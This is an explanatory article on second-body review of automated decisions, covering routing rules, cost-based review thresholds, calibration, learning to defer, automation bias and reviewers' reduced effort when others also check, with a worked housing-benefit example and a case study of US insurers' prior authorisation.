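# Second-body review of automated decisions: routing, concurrence and accountability

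## What it means for a second body to review an automated decision

In second-body review, a separate person, panel or office examines a decision that a computer system has helped to make, after a first reviewer has dealt with the case and before the decision takes effect. The second body may only give an opinion, or the decision may require its agreement. Breast-screening programmes send some mammograms to an arbitration panel. In child protection, a supervisor approves the social worker's proposal. Some organisations that use software to identify people ask a second official to confirm the match. People call all of these "review", although the reviewers' powers differ widely.

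### One claim and four roles

Martin Oakes works part-time in a warehouse and claims housing benefit, declaring an income of £900 a month. The benefit office's computer system compares his form with tax records, finds one month in which he earned £1,450, and marks the claim as doubtful, with a score of 68 out of 100. Claims scoring below 50 go straight to payment, but his goes to a case officer, the first reviewer. The officer sees the score and the mismatch and proposes to refuse the claim. A refusal is an adverse decision, one that goes against the person concerned.

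The office also has a routing rule for selecting cases that need another look. Any proposed refusal with a score between 50 and 80 goes to the second body, a panel of two experienced officers in a different building. Oakes's claim is a borderline case because the score leaves the right outcome in doubt. The panel reads his payslips, finds that the extra £550 was a single payment of holiday pay, and recommends paying the claim. The file then goes to the benefits manager, who is the decision-maker because she has the legal authority to grant or refuse the claim. The process therefore has four roles: the system, the first reviewer, the second body and the decision-maker. In a small office, the case officer might also hold the legal authority and so fill two of these roles.

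How much the panel's opinion helps Oakes depends on the power the office has given the panel. Under advisory review, the manager must consider the opinion but may still refuse the claim. The panel can delay a bad refusal and record its objection, but not prevent the refusal.

Concurrence is stronger because the refusal cannot take effect unless the panel agrees. The panel can block the refusal but cannot order payment, so what happens to Oakes depends on the default outcome, the rule that applies when the second body withholds its agreement or never answers. He gets his money if the default is payment, but if the claim stays open by default, he has neither rent money nor a refusal to appeal against.

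Suppose instead that two case officers had read the claim and disagreed, and a panel had to settle it. This is arbitration, a final ruling on a case after earlier reviewers disagreed, or on every case they flagged. An arbitration panel can order payment even if every earlier reviewer objected. It can also impose a refusal that one of the officers thought wrong, and nobody inside the office can undo that refusal.

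An appeal starts only after the refusal has taken effect, and usually only if Oakes brings it. A tribunal can reverse the decision and order back payment, but he will already have gone weeks without the money. Appeals therefore fall outside second-body review, as does sampling, in which staff check a selection of finished decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that the harm may already have happened by the time sampling turns up an error.

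### Full automation, people alone, and the ground between

Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without anyone examining the case first. Oakes would receive a refusal letter. When people decide alone, the case officer works from the form and the payslips and sees no score or recommendation. Oakes's office uses a mixed arrangement. It pays claims with low scores automatically, gives the rest to a person, and sends some of those to a second body.

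Such mixtures are commonly described by where the human stands in relation to "the loop". As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the terms, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions to review. The panel in Oakes's office is in the loop for the claims that reach it and plays no part in the others.

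The presence of a reviewer on an organisation chart is weak evidence that a human is really deciding, so the border with full automation is less firm than these definitions suggest. The EDPS describes HART, a scoring tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Official documents also disagree about what the human should do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) sorts 41 of them into three approaches, which place lighter or heavier demands on the overseer.

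### Misses and false alarms

A system that flags doubtful claims can raise a false alarm by flagging a correct claim, or miss a misstatement by passing the claim that contains it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 contain a misstatement.

| | Misstated claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | 80 | 90 (false alarms) | 170 |
| System passes the claim | 20 (misses) | 810 | 830 |
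| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves alone, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Even at these rates, more than half of the 170 flagged claimants have done nothing wrong, because correct claims outnumber misstated ones by nine to one. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that predictive values are more informative in actual screening, and that sensitivity and specificity mainly describe a test against a reference standard.

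Suppose the case officer proposes refusing all 170 flagged claims and the panel examines every one. If the panel clears 60 of the 90 honest claimants and mistakenly clears 8 of the 80 misstated claims, specificity rises from 90% to about 97%, while sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. A panel that sees only flagged cases can never raise sensitivity, however good it is, because it never sees the 20 misstated claims that were not flagged.

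If a positive from either reader is enough, a second reader who looks at every case increases both detections and false positives. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, call this the "Or" rule. They include Quekel's 2001 test on 100 chest X-rays, in which a single reader found 33% of lung cancers with a specificity of 92%, while two independent readers found 46% with a specificity of 87%. Whether a second body catches more cases or accuses fewer people depends heavily on how the office sets up the review.

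All of these percentages assume that someone knows the right answers. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, defined sensitivity and specificity in a study of tuberculosis X-rays for which the right answers were not known. Five experts read the same 1,256 films. One marked 50 as suspicious and another marked 100. One reader, on his first pass, missed 22% of the films he called positive on his second. Yerushalmy treated as positive the 61 films that at least three of the five experts had called positive. That is a reasonable stand-in for the truth, but it depends on the readers having worked independently. A benefit office that counts a refusal as correct because two officers agreed on it also uses agreement as a stand-in for the truth, often when the officers have not worked independently.

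### Automation bias

The case officer who refused Oakes may have read the payslips carelessly or been influenced by the score while reading them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as the officer did if the score of 68 prompted the refusal. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

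Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce a human reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. No real AI system produced the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and do not transfer directly to a clinic.

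The rates are much lower in other tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports how often people in an identification task dropped their own answer for an AI system's wrong one. The rate was 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

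Automated advice can still improve decisions when it is correct. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Reviewers are useful to the extent that they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the design of their work affects whether they try. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI readings of emissions figures in company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to let errors stand. Bonus pay for accuracy made no consistent difference. An office creates the same incentive to agree when accepting the score takes one click but an override (a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation) requires a written justification.

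The little direct evidence available suggests that adding a second body does not by itself prevent automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Participants did better when they had learned about the bias and the experimenters had urged them to verify the system. A separate panel differs from a crew deciding jointly, but a panel that sees the same score is exposed to the same bias. Social loafing, in which people put in less effort because someone else shares the task, may add to it.

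### Where the idea came from

Two-person checks are much older than the automated systems they are now used to supervise. Banks call theirs maker-checker. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citigroup, explains that one person, the maker, creates a payment request and a different person, the checker, approves it. The money does not move without that approval, so maker-checker is a simple form of concurrence.

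*Banking and Bookkeeping*, a textbook chapter from 2020, distinguishes dual control from functional separation, in which one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third signs the cheque. It gives bank guarantees, which are promises to cover the loss if another bank's loan goes bad, as an example of where dual control belongs. A fraudulent guarantee may not be discovered until the borrower defaults and the money has gone, so prevention is worth the effort. The same reasoning favours concurrence for adverse decisions whose damage is slow to surface or hard to repair. Dual control can also lapse quietly. The chapter reports that some Californian banks began ignoring customers' requests for two signatures on cheques after installing new processing equipment.

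Banks were guarding against dishonest staff as well as mistakes, while radiologists were concerned only with mistakes. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, traces double reading to the tuberculosis studies of the late 1940s, which found that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. Further research in the 1950s mostly agreed that a second independent reading reduced errors. Few services adopted it, partly, Lysen suggests, because of the extra workload and disputes over who counted as an expert. Denmark was an exception. *Dual reading as a routine procedure in mass radiography* (1955) gives results for 431,550 chest films, which the chief physician of each county read first and a central reader then read independently. By the 1990s developers were proposing the computer as a cheap second reader. In Oakes's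 office, by contrast, the machine reads first and people check it.

The closest precedent for his panel is probably in poor relief. According to VCU Libraries' *Charity Organization Societies*, these American charities of the late nineteenth century sent a paid agent to investigate whether each applicant was "worthy", and a committee of volunteers then decided. Supervision in social work dates from the same period, but *Why ongoing supervision in social casework* shows that it began as a means of education and only later took on other functions. A supervisor who signs off decisions in child protection is therefore responsible for teaching as well as inspection.

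### What a benefit office would need to know

Before setting up a panel like the one that read Oakes's payslips, an office would want answers to three questions. Does the second body catch errors that the system and the first reviewer missed, or does it mostly repeat them? If Oakes wrongly loses his benefit after a system, an officer, a panel and a manager have all had a part in the decision, who is responsible? Is this arrangement, with its added cost and delay, better than letting the system decide or leaving the case to a person who never sees the system's score?

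## Choosing which cases go to the second body

A second body can correct mistakes only in the cases it receives. Oakes's claim reached the panel because the case officer proposed a refusal and the score of 68 lay between 50 and 80. If the score had been 85, the refusal would have gone straight to the manager with the same mistake about holiday pay.

### Six triggers

An office can use any of six triggers, alone or in combination.

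| Trigger | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Score inside a doubtful band | Mistakes in either direction at middling scores | Mistakes at very high or very low scores |
| Disagreement between system and first reviewer | Mistakes that only one of them makes | Mistakes they share |
| Any proposed adverse decision | Wrongful refusals and penalties | Wrongful approvals |
| Any override | Wrong departures from correct advice | Wrong advice that the reviewer followed |
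| Request by the first reviewer | Mistakes the reviewer suspects | Mistakes the reviewer does not notice |
| Random sample | Some of every kind | Most of every kind, unless the sample is large |

Oakes's office sends a case to the panel only when it has both a proposed refusal and a doubtful score. This keeps the panel's workload small, but it exempts every refusal that scores above 80.

Disagreement between the system and the case officer is a useful signal only if one can be wrong when the other is right. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a paper on software that settles bets about real-world events, proposes using disagreement among AI agents, together with low confidence, as the signal for calling in a human arbitrator. It also warns that combining several judgements depends on their errors being independent. If the system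 and the case officer both mistake £1,450 for Oakes's normal pay, they agree and nothing triggers a review. Automation bias makes such shared mistakes more likely when the officer has already seen the score.

An override trigger would have worked against Oakes. If the officer had correctly decided to pay him despite the score, that decision would have gone to the panel, but the wrongful refusal would have taken effect without the panel's review. The trigger protects against careless or lenient officers but, like a compulsory written justification, it makes agreeing with the score easier than overriding it.

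Random selection before decisions take effect is the only trigger that needs no prior suspicion, but it finds individual errors slowly. In the hypothetical set, sending the panel a random 5% of the 830 claims that the system passed would add about 41 claims to its workload and uncover one misstatement on average. Random audits of unrouted cases are more useful for measuring how well the routing works than for finding individual errors.

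When an organisation sends only one kind of outcome for review, its choice reflects the error it fears most. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* describes the opposite of Oakes's panel, with US federal staff reviewing some decisions in the claimant's favour before they take effect. In fiscal year 2022 the agency began 5,662 reviews of decisions that a person's disability continued, 2.7% of all such decisions in one of its two disability programmes, and returned 110 as deficient. Such reviews can stop a wrongful award but do not help someone whom a state office has wrongly refused.

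### What a doubtful band should cost

Limits like the 50 and 80 in Oakes's office, which look arbitrary, can be derived by weighing how bad each outcome is. The method comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) let the machine reject a character instead of naming it, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Later papers usually cite Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for the resulting rule, known as the reject option.

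For a benefit claim, let q be the probability that an adverse decision is right, meaning that the claim really is misstated. Let F be the cost of a wrong adverse decision, M the cost of a missed one, and r the cost of a review. If the reviewer never errs, the office has three options with these expected costs:

- refuse without review: (1 − q) × F
- pay without review: q × M
- send the claim to the second body: r

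Review is the cheapest option when r is smaller than both of the other costs. The condition r < qM means that q must be above r/M, and the condition r < (1 − q)F means that q must be below 1 − r/F. The office should therefore send the claim to review when

r/M < q < 1 − r/F.

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 1,000, a missed misstatement 400 and a review 40. The band then runs from 0.10 to 0.96. If Oakes's score of 68 means that q is 0.68, refusing him without review has an expected cost of 320 and paying him without review 272, so a review costs less than either. At a q of 0.97, the expected cost of refusing falls to 30, which is less than the cost of a review. The band is asymmetric because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment, so the office accepts a 10% chance of paying wrongly but only a 4% chance of refusing wrongly.

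Real panels make mistakes, and if those mistakes cost 30 per case on average, the full cost of a review is 70 and the band shrinks to between 0.175 and 0.93. Using the same 30 for every claim is a simplification, since a panel may well err more often on some than on others.

The band disappears when review is expensive enough that r/M reaches 1 − r/F, or equivalently when r reaches FM/(F + M), which is about 286 in the example. The office should then refuse when q is above F/(F + M), about 0.71, and pay when it is below. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's approach to unequal costs and states this limit as a requirement that two rejection thresholds, here r/F and r/M, add up to no more than one.

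When both kinds of error cost 1 and a review costs c, the band runs from c to 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this simpler version to show that the office needs to know only which side of each limit q falls on, not its exact value. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above the upper limit of 0.8.

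### Calibration and confident errors

The derivation treats q as a calibrated probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70 in 100 of the claims given 70% are misstated. A score of 68 out of 100 does not necessarily mean a 68% chance that the claim is misstated. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, only 47% of the flagged claims were misstated. If every flagged claim scored 50 or more, the scores were too high on average.

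*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities cannot be known in practice. An office can at least compare past scores with verified outcomes and adjust the scores to match.

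Overconfidence is especially harmful because the score also determines whether the panel reviews the claim. Suppose the system gives 100 claims a probability of 0.97 and only 80 of them are misstated. Each unreviewed refusal then has a true expected cost of 200, five times the cost of a review. But 0.97 is above the upper limit of 0.96, so the panel sees none of the claims and 20 people wrongly lose their benefit. With perfect calibration, 3 of the 100 refusals would still be wrong, and the office would accept them because reviewing all 100 claims would cost 4,000 and prevent 3,000 worth of harm.

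Systems vary widely in how many errors they make with high confidence. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a favourable case, a language model tested on 1,218 prompts. Setting aside the least confident fifth of its answers, which contained about 64 of the 89 errors, cut the error rate from 7.3% to 2.6%. The most confident 35% of answers contained no errors.

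On medical questions, by contrast, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, found that a model's confidence was almost no guide to whether its answer was right. They had two small language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as the confidence score. Below full agreement, accuracy barely changed with the score. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was still wrong 21% of the time and the smaller one 32%, so a rule that sent only split answers to a doctor would have missed those errors.

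Asking a chatbot how confident it is can be just as misleading. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports the share of legal cases in which a chatbot was wrong but rated its confidence at 9 or more out of 10: 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) put 532 yes-or-no factual questions to GPT-4.1-mini, which answered 21% of them wrongly with at least 80% stated confidence. Cautious instructions that allowed the model to abstain cut this to 2.8%, but it then answered only 43% of the questions. Newer and larger models have surpassed several of these systems, and a fraud score fitted to past outcomes differs in kind from a chatbot's stated confidence, so an office would have to test its own scores.

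Testing is difficult because the routing rule also determines which outcomes the office learns. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of card fraud, where a bank may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through. In the set-up that Saketos and colleagues study, the right answer becomes known only when an expert reviews the case. A few lucky early results can therefore make a confidence level look safe, so that the system stops sending such cases to review and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far make plausible, which favours review when there is little evidence.

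### More doubtful cases than reviewers

A band from 0.10 to 0.96 might cover several hundred claims a week when the office's panel can read only fifty, so the office has to rank the claims. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that fixing the share of cases the system must decide leads to the same kind of rule as assigning a fixed loss to each review. The system keeps the cases with the lowest expected loss, people take the rest, and a lottery may settle ties at the threshold. Fixing the share also helps when the losses are hard to compare, as with a family's unpaid rent and an hour of an officer's time.

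In the benefit office, the expected loss on a claim is the smaller of (1 − q)F and qM. The panel takes the claims with the largest expected losses until its time runs out, and the loss on the last claim it takes is the effective price of a review. With the costs used above, a band from 0.50 to 0.80 corresponds to a price of 200, since 200/400 is 0.50 and 1 − 200/1,000 is 0.80. If a review costs 40, Oakes's office is treating panel time as five times as expensive as it is. A refusal at a q of 0.85 gets no review, even though its expected loss of 150 is more than the 40 a review would cost. That may be unavoidable if the panel is full, but it is also a reason to enlarge the panel.

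Each claim that joins the review queue also delays those behind it, so sending a claim for review adds more delay when the backlog is long. Saketos and colleagues derive the best policy for this situation, under which the system's answer can stand at a lower level of accuracy as the queue grows. In their simulations the queue held at most eight cases, and when it was full the system's answer stood whatever the score. An office that followed such a policy would send a claim to a panel when the queue was short and refuse an identical claim without a panel when it was long. The model minimises total cost and assumes that the experts are always right, so it leaves out any duty to treat like cases alike.

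Ranking by risk alone can also waste reviews on cases that the reviewer cannot correct. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose ranking by review value instead. This is the chance that an answer is wrong, multiplied by how easily a reviewer can correct it and how much it matters, then divided by the cost of the review. They tested both rankings on 720 AI answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with time to review 144. Both rankings selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of those selected by risk and about 102 of those selected by review value.

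Despite the gain, the review-value queue left more serious errors untouched, because these were often hard to repair. In one run, none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence went to review. This would matter in a benefit office, where a panel that followed the formula strictly might correct many arithmetical slips but never review the complicated files. Park and colleagues also set the repairability of each type of error in advance instead of measuring what human reviewers could fix.

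### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sends a case to people because the system is uncertain, without asking whether people would do better. Learning to defer trains the routing rule on the records of both. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. Each training example contains a case, the right answer and the answer an expert gave. From these the system learns to classify cases and to estimate when it should hand one over. If all errors cost the same and a review costs nothing, the best rule is to defer whenever

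P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(system's best answer is right on this case).

Suppose the system is right on 70% of claims with foreign payslips and the panel on only 65%. Sending these claims to the panel would produce more errors, even though they look doubtful. On claims involving holiday pay, the system might be right 90% of the time and the panel 97%, so those claims should go to the panel despite their high scores. The panel may do better because it has information the system lacks, as Oakes's panel did when it read his payslips.

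Comparing accuracy treats a wrongful refusal and a missed misstatement as equally bad. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses expected cost instead and limits how many cases each reviewer may take. Its experiments concern fraud in applications, and a first model chooses which applications people see at all. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, likewise argues for counting what happens in human review as part of the system's performance. Otherwise, a routing rule can look good because the system makes few errors on the cases it keeps, even if the reviewers handle the others badly.

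Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their version of learning to defer tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts, it beat the standard version on images of everyday objects, chest X-rays and hate speech. The method only works if someone quickly checks the expert's decisions, so a benefit office that learns of its mistakes from appeals months later could not use it to respond to a drop in its panel's accuracy that day.

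When there are several possible reviewers, the routing rule should in principle pick the most accurate one for the case and defer if that person is at least as accurate as the automated system. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding reviewers can lower accuracy in practice, even though the rule could in theory ignore them. They gave an image classifier a growing pool of simulated specialists, each 85% accurate on its own five kinds of dog, 75% accurate on other dogs and guessing on everything else. The accuracy of the classifier and specialists together fell as the pool grew.

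The fault lies in a common training method that divides a single total among the possible answers and the experts. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. With one expert who is 80% accurate, the two answers' shares are 0.50 and 0.06. With five such experts, the shares shrink to 0.18 and 0.02, and the classifier has much more trouble learning to tell the two answers apart. To fix this, Liu and colleagues count only one expert per training example, the one the model rates highest among those who got it right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that a series of earlier repairs to the shared scheme each left some fault, and they train the classifier alongside a separate estimate for each expert.

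According to *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), a few experts are often the best choice for most cases, which makes it hard to learn when the others would be better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that the method would give every case to the best fraud analyst, whose limited time should go to the hardest ones. The standard method also needs every expert's answer to every training case, so six officers and 10,000 old claims would mean 60,000 readings. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of readings by asking only some of the experts about each case.

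*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) routes cases without training a router. The system lists the answers it cannot yet rule out, and if more than one remains, the case goes to the expert with the best past record at telling those answers apart. This could suit a diagnosis with many possibilities. When the only options are to pay or refuse, both answers remain on the list in every doubtful case, so the method just chooses the officer who is most accurate overall.

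### Insurers that send only possible denials to clinicians

American health insurers route cases by outcome. Many treatments need prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement to pay before the patient receives care. Motter (2025), in *AI & Health Insurance*, reported the position of AHIP, the insurers' trade association, that plans may automate approvals but their medical staff individually review complex cases that could end in a denial. Motter also wrote that algorithms could approve up to 80% of requests. *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (Word & Brown, 2025) reports that AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers made a similar promise to state regulators. The National Health Law Program, a patients' rights group, replied that the insurers' commitments largely repeated existing obligations.

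In July 2026 the chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group told reporters that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports this statement and a reply from Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has an interest in fewer denials. Sutter accepts that the statement is technically true but argues that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway".

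Clinicians can make every denial while software determines which patients risk one. Suppose software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and refers the other 200 to clinicians, who deny 50. All 50 patients come from the group the software selected. If two patients have equally good grounds for treatment but the software fails to match one patient's records to the coverage rules, only that patient risks denial. The clinician can approve that patient's request but can't make the selection fairer.

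In terms of the cost rule, these insurers act as though a wrongful denial were so harmful that the upper limit of the band reaches 1. A confident but mistaken refusal, which could go unreviewed in Oakes's office, therefore goes to a clinician, and this protects patients if the clinicians review properly. Errors among the automatic approvals cost the insurer money but do not deprive the patient of care. Patients still face the delay and the risk that the reviewer will endorse a bad recommendation.

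There is reason to worry about the second of these. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that the reviews are not thorough and that insurers press reviewers to follow the software. It cites a study of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people, in which nearly 82% of appeals against denials succeeded. Patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, so this is not the error rate for all denials, and the paper also notes that people and older software made many wrong decisions. It says there is little concrete evidence on how well the AI tools work. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for routed and unrouted requests, which would at least show what happens to the people the software selects.

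A government pilot has brought the same argument into traditional Medicare. Since January 2026, the WISeR model has required prior authorisation for certain services in six states, with private companies using AI to help assess the requests. The Medicare agency says any recommendation not to pay must come from a licensed clinician, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say busy clinicians often defer to the AI. One of the companies says its technology only automates approvals. Officials in its state, Texas, estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot.

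Use of the affected services fell after the pilot began, but the cause is less clear. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other affected services by 19.5% in the first six months. Because the other states had no such requirement, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI's routing from the overall burden of seeking approval. The researchers do not know whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* gives an example of that burden. A 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, because he learned only on the first trip that he needed approval.

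Mello and colleagues would keep automatic approval for straightforward requests. For each complex request, insurers would have to attest that a medical professional had assessed it without an AI-written summary of the file or a recommendation to deny the request, even if this saved less time.

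## What the second reviewer sees, and how far its judgement is independent

Mello and colleagues' rule would take extra time. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on how often clinicians would otherwise repeat the AI system's mistakes after reading its summary and recommendation.

### What a second check adds when errors overlap

Suppose a checker finds 70% of the errors in a set of files. A second checker of equal skill who works independently finds 70% of the errors the first one missed, so together they find 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this calculation and adds that a third independent checker would bring the total to 97.3%. Cymek also warns that people who repeat each other's work are rarely independent in practice.

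Some errors are hard for anyone to see, and two officers with the same training may overlook the same things. If each checker misses a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

A ρ of 0 means the misses are independent, and a ρ of 1 means the two checkers miss exactly the same errors. With m at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, the checkers both miss 19.5% of the errors (0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195), so the pair finds 80.5%. The second checker then catches only 35% of the errors that got past the first, half as many as an independent checker would.

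The correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes depends partly on what the second reviewer sees. Oakes's panel could have received his payslips, the score of 68, the officer's proposal to refuse and the officer's reasons, or only some of these. The review is blinded if the panel does not see the officer's opinion, but blinding does little to prevent a mistake that the score encourages both the officer and the panel to make.

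The formula also assumes that each checker's effort is fixed. If people work less carefully because somebody else is checking too, m rises. If one checker working alone at full effort finds 70% of the errors, adding a second independent checker brings no benefit when each then finds only 45%, because together they still find 70%. At a correlation of 0.5, the benefit is gone when each finds 58%.

### Less effort when someone else is checking

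Social loafing is a risk when people supervise machines. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Everyone did two tasks alone. Some also verified an automated controller alone, while others believed they shared this third task with a partner. A full check meant opening two raw readings to see whether the controller's diagnosis was right. People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. The controller never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many failures they would catch.

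Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared people working alone with people working in pairs in two experiments. Some pairs expected feedback on their individual performance, while others knew that only the team's result would count. People in pairs without individual feedback each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

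The effect of a 25% loss depends on how many failures people find when working alone. If one person alone finds 89% of failures, two independent partners who each find a quarter fewer also reach 89%, so the second person adds nothing. If one person alone finds 70%, the weakened pair still reaches 77%. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each new person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three still beat a single operator, but larger teams eventually do worse.

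Research on aircrews had raised the same doubt earlier. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students in which a computerised aid prompted some of them. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew their other instruments were always right. Even so, students with the aid performed better over the whole session.

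Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A reviewer who has learned to distrust a high fraud score may therefore still overlook a problem in a claim that the system passed. Adding a second crew member made no difference in the aircrew research, but the research did not measure how hard people were checking, so loafing is only one possible explanation. Crew members may also have put in full effort and missed the same things.

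The evidence on accountability also conflicts. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated routes and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Cymek's participants, by contrast, responded to the prospect of individual feedback. Both findings can be right, because the pilots were professionals and their study did not compare pairs with and without individual results. Cymek's study is closer to the situation in a benefit office, and it supports keeping a separate record of what each officer and panel member found.

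### Blinded and informed second checks

Partners in these experiments worked at the same time, but a second body works after the first reviewer, so the office can choose whether to show it the first reviewer's result.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared the two versions in a simulated chemical plant where people also had other tasks. As Cymek describes the study, people who could not see their partner's result put in as much effort as people working alone, whether they checked first or second. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner verified much less and found fewer defects. Teams still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

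In 2024 Cymek repeated the comparison with a task closer to breast screening, and participants had no other task to do at the same time. They searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared 36 times among many Fs, and moved a sharpening tool over each image so that the computer could record where they looked. In the blinded experiment, 60 people worked alone, as first inspector or as second inspector. In the informed experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks supposedly made by the first. These marks were scripted to be correct for the first 240 images and then stop, leaving nine targets unmarked in the last 80.

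| | Targets found | Seconds per image | False alarms per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded experiment: person alone | 40% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Blinded experiment: pair | 71% | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Informed experiment: person alone | 36% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Informed experiment: first inspector | 44% | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Informed experiment: second inspector | 34% | 7.0 | 0.4 |
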